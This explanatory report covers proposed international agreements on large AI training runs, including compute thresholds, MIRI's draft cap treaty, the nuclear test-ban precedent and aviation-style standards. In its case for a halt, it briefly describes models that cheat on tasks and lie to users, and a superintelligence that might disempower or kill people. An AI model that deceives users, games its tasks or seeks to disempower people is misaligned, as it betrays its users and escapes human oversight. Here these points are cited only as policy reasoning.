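# International agreement on large-scale AI training: the precedents from nuclear and other technology regimes, and their limits

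## Large training runs and the kinds of agreement states could make about them

An international agreement on large-scale AI training would cover training runs, the very large computations that produce the most capable AI models. Its most important parties would be the United States and China. It could range from a shared statement of what governments expect of the companies that carry out these runs to a ban on all runs above a stated size. As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists. Proposals for one borrow from arms-control treaties, civil aviation standards, nuclear non-proliferation, and the 1946 plan to place atomic energy under international control. They differ widely in what they would permit, but nearly all of them focus on training runs and their size.

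### What a training run is and how its size is counted

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that finds these numbers. The computer feeds data through the model, compares the output with the desired one, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Language models are trained in two stages, which Kaplan (2026) describes for the models of the American developer Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it learns among other things to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is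 called inference. It uses the same kinds of chips but does not count towards the size of the training run that produced the model.

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip makers also quote speeds in FLOP per second, which can be confused with this total. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP.

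Developers seldom publish how much computation a training run used, so most public numbers are estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes how Epoch AI arrives at its numbers. Where a developer reports the total, Epoch AI uses it. Otherwise it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's design and training data. If it can't, it multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, which requires a guess about how busy the chips were. The best estimates are accurate to within a factor of three either way, at 90% confidence. The most speculative are accurate only to within a factor of 31, so a run that Epoch AI tentatively puts at 10^26 FLOP might have taken anything from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

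Epoch AI's figure also counts only the final run, not the experiments that lead up to it. On that count, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although developing it probably took more in total. Governments that wanted to write a compute figure into an agreement would have to settle where a run begins and ends.

An official who visits a data center sees chips, not operations, so it is useful to be able to convert one into the other. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP that must finish in 90 days, on Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that serves as the usual unit of comparison. Suppose each chip delivers 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its rated peak in a common number format, because chips in a large cluster spend time waiting for data. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

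10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 26,000 chips

Doubling the length of a training run halves the number of chips it needs, so a patient developer can work with a smaller building. The 26,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP are also no longer a large number. They would have been about 1.5% of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would do the same work as a mixed fleet of chips). GPT-4 took OpenAI 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size in a month.

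### Why size became a handle for policy

Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, though the relation is rough because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. Measuring computation is useful to regulators because a developer can calculate a run's FLOP before starting it, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for building oversight on compute, meaning the amount of computing work or the chips that do it. Frontier models require compute, and the data centers that supply it are large enough to detect. Chips can be withheld, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Compute also comes in measurable quantities. Finally, few companies control it, and one firm, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most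 advanced AI chips. No other ingredient of AI has all five properties, which partly explains why people who agree on little else about AI policy keep proposing oversight of compute.

As of December 2, 2026, Our World in Data's highest estimate of training compute, drawn from Epoch AI's database, was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. On the assumptions above, that is equivalent to some 240,000 H100s running for 90 days. The top seven models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and none from a Chinese developer. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI puts the growth for frontier language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. At fivefold growth, the record rises tenfold in less than a year and a half.

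The list is far from complete. About half of the models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest. Companies keep the number secret for competitive reasons, but on December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have taken more. Even so, the disclosure means that a list of the largest known runs can leave out some of the most capable models.

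### Thresholds already in law

Legislators began basing rules on training size before diplomats did. Several jurisdictions have adopted a compute threshold, which is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
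| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers also a public safety framework | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers also registration and a public safety framework | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |

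New York's law best shows what such a duty involves in practice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, after changes that brought it closer to California's, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), every developer of a model above the threshold must publish reports on it and tell the state within 72 hours of a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over the model that injures someone. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register on a portal that the state opened on November 10 and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1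 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many more models. GPT-4 was the first to pass it, and about 30 had done so by 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP, by Epoch AI's count, was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Anthropic, which had called California's 10^26 threshold a starting point, has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 in regulating large developers, IT之家 reports.

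None of these rules limits the size of a training run. A company may use 10^28 FLOP for a run in California if it files and publishes what the law requires. The closest to a prohibition was the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule of January 2025 that used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models". It restricted where the weights of a finished model could be sent but did not restrict training, and the Commerce Department abandoned it that May. The existing thresholds therefore show that individual governments can set a compute threshold and attach disclosure requirements to it, but they provide no precedent for one government stopping a run because another objected.

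### From a common position to joint control

Agreements between states could go much further than this, or not as far. Suppose a company plans a run of 10^27 FLOP, slightly above the present record, in a state that has signed such an agreement. To finish in 90 days, it needs about 260,000 H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, prices 16 of these chips at very roughly $500,000 in its *Summary* of a draft treaty, so the hardware would cost about $8 billion. If the site used as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's fleet did in 2025, it would need close to 300 megawatts, enough for over 200,000 American homes. The host government would almost certainly notice a site this large, but it might not know what the chips were computing.

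The weakest agreement is a common position, a statement by several governments of how they judge large training runs and what they expect of those who conduct them. If the governments declared that nobody should begin a run above 10^27 FLOP without a published safety plan, and a company did so anyway, its host state would owe the others an explanation. A common position need not be binding, and it requires no inspectors and perhaps no new law. It can still establish a shared definition of a large run, which every stronger agreement needs. But a common position on AI may not cover training size at all. MIRI imagines the United States and China reaching its proposed treaty in stages, and the joint commitment in the first stage concerns only uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

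Notification adds a duty to tell the other parties about a training run, which can still go ahead as planned. In MIRI's next stage, the two countries announce major training runs to each other in advance and periodically disclose information about their most consequential systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sketches a procedure in which the developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the company that rents out the chips checks the notice before granting access. For the 10^27 FLOP run, the host state would first need the power to compel such a notice from its own companies. The 2023 executive order gave the US government this kind of power for less than fifteen months. The host state would then have to tell a rival at least the size and date of a project that it may well regard as a strategic asset.

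Under shared safety standards, a large training run could go ahead only if it met agreed conditions. States might agree on tests for dangerous capabilities at fixed points in the run, on protection of the weights against theft, and on results that oblige the developer to stop. The host state would need a regulator with the technical staff to judge the evidence and the legal power to refuse one of the country's richest companies. It would also have to accept foreign governments judging that regulator. The UN board's brief extends this idea to a licensing system in which only certified developers from participating jurisdictions get access to large-scale compute. Such a system would restrict who may train as well as how they train. Restrictions on who may train are the core of non-proliferation, and states could attach them to almost any of the agreements described here.

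A cap is a ban on training runs above a stated size, and its effect depends on that size. A cap of 10^28 FLOP would allow the imagined run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents the MIRI draft in full, sets the limit at 10^24, a thousandth of the run's size. Some models already in circulation used more compute than that; Scher and colleagues cite about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Under that limit, the host state would have to stop the company and satisfy the other parties that nobody else on its territory was secretly doing the same thing. The second task is much larger because it means accounting for chips.

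The draft starts that accounting at clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. By the conversion above, 16 H100s would need two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft begins to require approval, and four years to reach the ban. Between those two sizes, a developer may train only after reporting its code, data and expected FLOP, and only with the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site. The treaty's technical body could then pause the run if something alarmed it. A higher cap would forbid less, and hidden runs above it would be bigger, but raising the cap would not by itself make those runs easy to rule out.

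Under joint control, the parties would own or direct the largest runs together through a common institution. The host state would supply land and electricity for the 10^27 FLOP run, but the institution would decide whether it began, who could see the weights and who could use the finished model. Foreign staff would have the right to work in the building. The UN brief mentions a similar but more modest arrangement, in which the parties build and guard neutral data centers together for sensitive computations. Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the alternatives to their treaty, but reject them all because, they argue, nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, whoever controls them.

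The ranking from weak to strong holds only for typical versions of each kind of agreement. A safety standard that no developer could meet would stop a training run as effectively as a cap, and a high cap might constrain a company less than a strict standard.

There are five views on which of these agreements, if any, governments should seek. Some people want a treaty that caps the size of training runs, while others want common safety standards like those in civil aviation. A third group would limit who can train at scale, as nuclear non-proliferation limits who can have nuclear weapons, and a fourth would put the largest runs under joint international control. A fifth group opposes any agreement on training scale. These groups disagree about whether governments see the same danger, whether the size of a training run is the right thing to limit, whether anyone could check compliance, and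 whether rivals would hold back.

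## The case for a treaty that caps the size of training runs

The most complete proposal for a cap is MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues released it in November 2025 and published it again in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. The treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. People could keep using existing models, but developers could no longer train larger or generally more capable ones.

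### The argument for a halt

Training finds a model's weights, but nobody can read the model's goals from them or write chosen goals into them. Scher and colleagues expect that a superintelligence built this way would pursue aims its makers never chose. It might then kill or disempower people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of doing something else. As evidence that developers are not on course to prevent this, they point to easier problems that remain unsolved. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users even though developers try to train them not to.

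That does not prove that superintelligence would be fatal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not defend the claim in full. Their case for a treaty needs only a weaker claim. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should move governments to act, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A reader can therefore accept the argument even if they think MIRI is much too pessimistic. A government that puts the risk at one in a million could not accept it, though it might want a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of AI to make weapons.

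The halt also has to come early. If a government waits until tests reveal clear danger, a dangerous model will already exist, and the government will have to police how people use it as well as what they train, which takes far more invasive checks. The same holds once a model can do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have that ability, so they built the draft around controls on training. That judgment is now more than a year old, and they warned that delay would weaken the plan.

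A country that stops alone gains little. By one estimate, if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, the ban must eventually cover the whole world.

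A treaty can still begin with two countries, the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. Scher and colleagues think that together they could bring in nearly all other states, partly by controlling access to chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sellers would normally have to refuse outsiders. The paper offers little support for its forecast that other states would join, beyond the influence of the two countries.

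### What the draft permits and forbids

Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. Above that threshold, a developer needs inspectors' approval and may use only techniques on an approved list. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned, but the treaty's technical body can make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

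A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of a finished model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so a treaty could not take them back, but it could forbid large improvements to them. The draft therefore treats any new training of a pre-treaty model as post-training.

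The hardware rules are meant to make the training rules enforceable. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country must find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored site. A smaller private cluster could still exceed the 10^22 threshold undetected, but it would need years to reach 10^24. Owners keep their chips and may use them to run existing models, but they must give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

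### Restrictions on research

A cap on computation would not stay effective for long if researchers kept finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. The draft therefore restricts research too, which few arms-control treaties have done. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods for spreading a run over many small sites. They also cover faster AI chips and better ways of making them, partly because a data center with more efficient chips uses less power and is easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, stays legal.

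The technical body would divide restricted research into a controlled class, which it would monitor, and a banned class. Governments could not fund or publish banned research or allow anyone to teach it. Each would need an agency to punish violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because there are few key people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

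Proponents of a cap cite American law as precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was created, even if a private citizen had worked it out. When a publication tried to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government went to court and then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this doctrine violates freedom of speech. The government also treated cryptography as a munition until 1996. A milder precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some experiments with recombinant DNA.

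None of these precedents comes close to what the draft requires. Atomic research began in secret government programs, whereas AI researchers have published openly for decades and private companies hold the know-how. Biologists at Asilomar set aside only certain dangerous experiments, while other research in their field continued. Scher and colleagues concede that widespread know-how makes a ban difficult and that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. They call research bans "normally a bad idea" but include one because they see no other way to keep the cap meaningful.

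### Who decides, and what happens to violators

An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Both must agree before the council acts, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

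This arrangement gives each power a reason to join, since neither can outvote the other. But a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, requires the council's consensus, so as long as the council has two members, either can block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft has both countries run their own intelligence efforts and gives them everything the technical body learns. A country that was refused an inspection would have to decide for itself what the refusal meant.

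A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. If the council then finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, individual states may take what the draft calls Protective Actions against members or outsiders, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. The attacker must have credible evidence, publicly explain its purpose and stop once the threat has ended. The other members promise not to retaliate. A country that wants to leave the treaty must give twelve months' notice and surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it can still be attacked after leaving if it tries to build superintelligence.

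Scher and colleagues spell this out because they regard deterrence as the core of the agreement. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases, nuclear-armed states attacked a country without nuclear weapons. These attacks provide some precedent for stopping a small country outside the treaty, but hardly any for an American strike on a Chinese data center or a Chinese strike on an American one.

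### The costs, and an earlier draft

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposed treaty. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse the new powers to monitor chips and follow researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse on this last point, since an aligned superintelligence might leave somewhere between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

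An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap banned training above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as the MIRI draft, and regulated it from 10^21. It was stricter in one respect, because it also banned possessing and using models above the limit, which would have made many existing models illegal. In most other respects it was looser. It left the inspection agency to later negotiations, did not say how many chips made a "large concentration" that states must report, and put no restrictions on research. It dealt with better algorithms through an annual meeting in Geneva to review the limit. It would have entered into force once any two states had ratified it, whether or not they had an AI industry. The MIRI draft fills many of these gaps, but the provisions that fill them are also much of what makes it hard to accept.

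### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Scher and colleagues defend a numerical limit because, they argue, numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of words. Their main precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union, but the treaty's history only partly supports their argument.

By 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons only underground, because a 1963 treaty had banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had hoped to agree on limits for their strategic forces at a summit in Moscow that July. When they could not, they needed something else to sign, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). They signed a ban on weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield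 (explosive energy) of the Hiroshima bomb.

The 150-kiloton limit came out of bargaining within the American government. The head of its arms-control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then learned overnight that the Pentagon insisted on at least 150, and he raised the American offer before the Soviets had replied. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that 150 was most likely chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons program.

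The yield limit did not apply until March 31, 1976, and both sides could test above it until then. The United States tested designs at two to seven times the limit, and the director of its Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests provided the data for the MX and Trident II warheads. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the negotiators also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, according to an understanding reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

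Each country was to check the other with its own instruments. An explosion sends waves through the earth, and seismologists turn the strength of those waves into a magnitude. The yield then follows from a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

The United States had derived A and B from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is old and cold and transmits it well. The same bomb therefore looked bigger in Kazakhstan, and estimates of Soviet yields depended on the correction for this difference. American scientists had known of the problem since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

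When the limit took effect, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration complained privately to Moscow. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting but, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, recommended a correction only about half as large as the data indicated. The smaller correction made false alarms more likely, and through the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed the charges on the failure to account for the difference in geology.

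The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, reached a similar conclusion from the statistics. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best yield estimates above the limit, as did about the same number of American tests measured by the same methods. This is the expected result if both countries obeyed the treaty, because measurement error makes about half of the tests conducted right at a limit appear to exceed it.

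A country that cheated could not choose the direction of the measurement error. Officials had described that error as a factor of two and told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test had about one chance in 40 of appearing legal and the same chance of measuring 600 kilotons or more. Seismologists could also have narrowed the range by combining estimates from types of waves whose errors were independent. With n such methods, each accurate to a factor of two, the combined estimate is accurate to a factor of 2^(1/√n), or about 1.5 for three methods.

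President Reagan wanted a different technique, CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield. In 1988 the two countries tried out their methods on each other's territory, in Nevada on August 17 and in Kazakhstan on September 14. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, an American participant said his country had never before seen Soviet yields. The Nevada test embarrassed the United States because CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. The distant seismic instruments that American officials had called unreliable gave 140, according to the Soviet news agency TASS.

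In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols, which provided for on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons and inspections for those above 35. The treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed. *Lab-to-Lab*, a retrospective from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies on cooperation between the two countries' weapons scientists, credits the joint experiment with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine see the whole argument over CORRTEX as a diversion that opponents of a complete test ban used to gain time. Neither was neutral, since Van der Vink had directed the study for Congress and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But a former Reagan official described the same strategy in print in 1988.

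The limit itself held up fairly well. Both countries said they observed it for fourteen years without ratification, and the best statistical evidence supports this. But they kept quarreling, now over the accuracy of measurements rather than the meaning of words, and each government could pick the error bars that suited its policy. A cap on training could lead to similar disputes. Epoch AI's best outside estimates of a run's size are accurate only to within a factor of three, worse than the factor of two that contributed to a decade of accusations. Inspectors could count the operations of a declared run directly, so disputes would mostly concern suspected secret runs. The treaty's history also suggests agreeing on a method of measurement and a tolerance for honest mistakes before the first accusation. It also suggests leaving little time between signing the treaty and starting the cap, since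 developers would use that time as the weapons laboratories did.

The parallel with nuclear tests fails because training runs are harder to detect. Seismic stations around the world can register a 150-kiloton explosion without the cooperation of the country responsible, so both governments knew when a test had happened and argued about its size. A training run produces no such signal. Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues accept that outside measurements of power use, heat and network traffic give only clues, and that reliable verification would probably require equipment or inspectors inside the data center.

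The limit on nuclear tests and the cap on training runs also differ in how much cheating would be acceptable. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted uncertain measurements because an occasional test somewhat above 150 kilotons would have given the Soviet Union little military advantage. If MIRI is right about the danger, a single hidden training run could cause the disaster the cap is meant to prevent.

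### A cap below the models already in use

Both militaries gave up little under the 150-kiloton limit because they had already tested the larger weapons they wanted. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would require AI developers to give up a great deal. When Scher and colleagues proposed it, they described it as slightly below the size of models near the state of the art. The largest known run is now about 940 times the cap. Critics can fairly ask why governments should forbid new models much smaller than those that millions of people already use without catastrophe.

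The authors reply that nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous. A cap set too low would block some useful technology but could be raised later, while one set too high might allow an irreversible disaster. They also expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would by then do more than one trained with the same amount does today. They point out that countries have accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads.

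The point about unequal mistakes is the strongest argument, but it persuades only those who already take the risk of extinction seriously. The historical examples are weaker. START still let each side deploy 6,000 warheads, whereas the draft would let the owner of a frontier model keep running it but not train a replacement of the same size. A single run to update the model could use at most 10^23 FLOP, about 1/9,400 of the compute used in the largest known training run.

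A treaty could start with a high cap and lower it over time. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested this for nuclear tests. It proposed starting with a limit of, say, 10 kilotons, which existing methods could verify, then building the monitoring network for a lower limit and reducing the limit as experience accumulated. Governments would find this approach easier to accept for AI as well. Scher and colleagues would introduce their treaty in stages, but none of the stages includes a higher cap. They are cautious because governments might discover that a threshold was too high only after someone had trained a dangerous model below it.

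## The case for common safety standards, as in civil aviation

Advocates of common safety standards would let a training run of any size go ahead if its developer met agreed conditions before and during the run, so they don't have to guess which runs are too large. A compute threshold would still be useful, but only to pick out the runs that regulators must examine.

Common safety standards appeal to people who expect AI to do much good and who think the danger depends mainly on how developers work. A compute cap stops careful and reckless developers at the same number of FLOP, whereas a standard is meant to stop only the reckless ones. Governments would also have to commit to less at the start. Several jurisdictions already require safety reports from developers of large models, so a first agreement could just make those rules compatible. The precedent is civil aviation, in which governments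 that distrust each other let each other's airliners fly over their cities.

### How the aviation regime works

Fifty-two states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago on December 7, 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 members. The Soviet Union stayed away from the conference and joined only in 1970. Under the convention, each state controls its own airspace, and scheduled airlines need its permission to enter, which it can make conditional on safety. The convention does not cover military aircraft.

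ICAO's governing council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states object. No parliament has to ratify them. There are now about 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects from runway markings to pilots' eyesight. A state that cannot or will not follow a standard may opt out, but Article 38 of the treaty requires it to tell ICAO how its own rules differ, and ICAO informs the other members. The United States has filed a long list of such differences.

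Article 33 gives states a reason to comply. Members must accept one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licenses if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. China has written this condition into its civil aviation law. Without such recognition, an airline might need separate approval for each aircraft and pilot in every country it served.

For half a century ICAO had no systematic way to check whether states kept their promises, but since 1999 it has audited all of them. The auditors examine a government's laws, inspectors, licensing and accident investigations, and leave the government to oversee its airlines. States on average satisfy roughly 70% of the audited items, so many countries have serious gaps even in this well-established regime.

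ICAO publishes the results but cannot impose penalties, so governments with large aviation markets do. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether other countries' regulators meet ICAO standards. If a country fails, its airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones, and airlines that do not yet fly there cannot start. Mexico failed in May 2021 and took more than two years to regain its rating. During that time, American airlines added routes between the two countries while Mexican airlines could not.

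Flying has become very safe. In 2024, ICAO counted 95 accidents among some 37 million scheduled commercial departures, including ten fatal accidents that killed 296 people. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculated that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. ICAO deserves only part of the credit. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the improvement to the national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports that work within ICAO's framework.

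### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

A new aircraft design needs approval from the regulator in the manufacturer's country. Under agreements between governments, regulators elsewhere rely heavily on that regulator's findings. This avoids much duplicate work, but it also means that regulators around the world can repeat one regulator's mistake.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. One of these aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing had changed the software so that it could move the horizontal tail about four times as far each time it activated, and key FAA officials did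 not know. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to employees paid by Boeing, who acted on the agency's behalf. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded it the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA did not ground it until March 13, three days after the crash.

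An ICAO audit would hardly have prevented any of this, because auditors ask whether a country has a competent regulator, and the FAA was among the most respected in the world. Other governments' power to reject the FAA's judgment was what finally worked, and an AI agreement would need to give governments the same power. A regulator that cannot judge the evidence itself will end up depending on the company it is supposed to check. This problem would be worse in AI, where Trager and colleagues found that the expertise needed to write standards sat largely in a small number of private organizations.

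### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), adapted from the aviation regime, that would set minimum standards and certify countries. To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the standards into its laws and show that it could enforce them. Its own regulator would oversee its companies. This arrangement is partly meant to protect secrets, since international inspectors in a leading laboratory could learn its training methods and pass them on. A country too small to build its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.

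The 10^27 FLOP run imagined earlier would need three licenses under one version of the scheme. The project would need one because it exceeds 10^24 FLOP. Before starting, the developer would have to tell its regulator how, on what data and with which chips it planned to train the model, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The regulator would need the technical means to check that the run took place on those chips, and it would later control access to the finished model. The developer would also need a license, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance. The data center would need the third because it has more than 1,000 advanced chips, and its operator would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

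Trager and colleagues offer these numbers only as examples, but the MIRI draft bans training at 10^24 FLOP, the point at which their proposal would only begin to require a license. Their thresholds for data centers and training runs also fit together badly. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, so a data center just too small to need a license could host a training run that required one.

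Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt these restrictions to get its own certificate. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort, which each government hopes another will make. Under the stronger rule, a government that kept trading with a violator would risk its own certificate, so the effort would go into avoiding punishment instead. Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties with trade provisions much more likely to achieve their aims. They also admit that the strong version would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few large markets left.

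Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more in AI than in air safety or nuclear non-proliferation. The great powers all wanted safe air travel, and the states with nuclear weapons all wanted to stop others from getting them. They warn that in AI, each power might use the IAIO to learn what its rivals' companies could do. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. This would give the United States and China a say, but it would not make them agree on standards.

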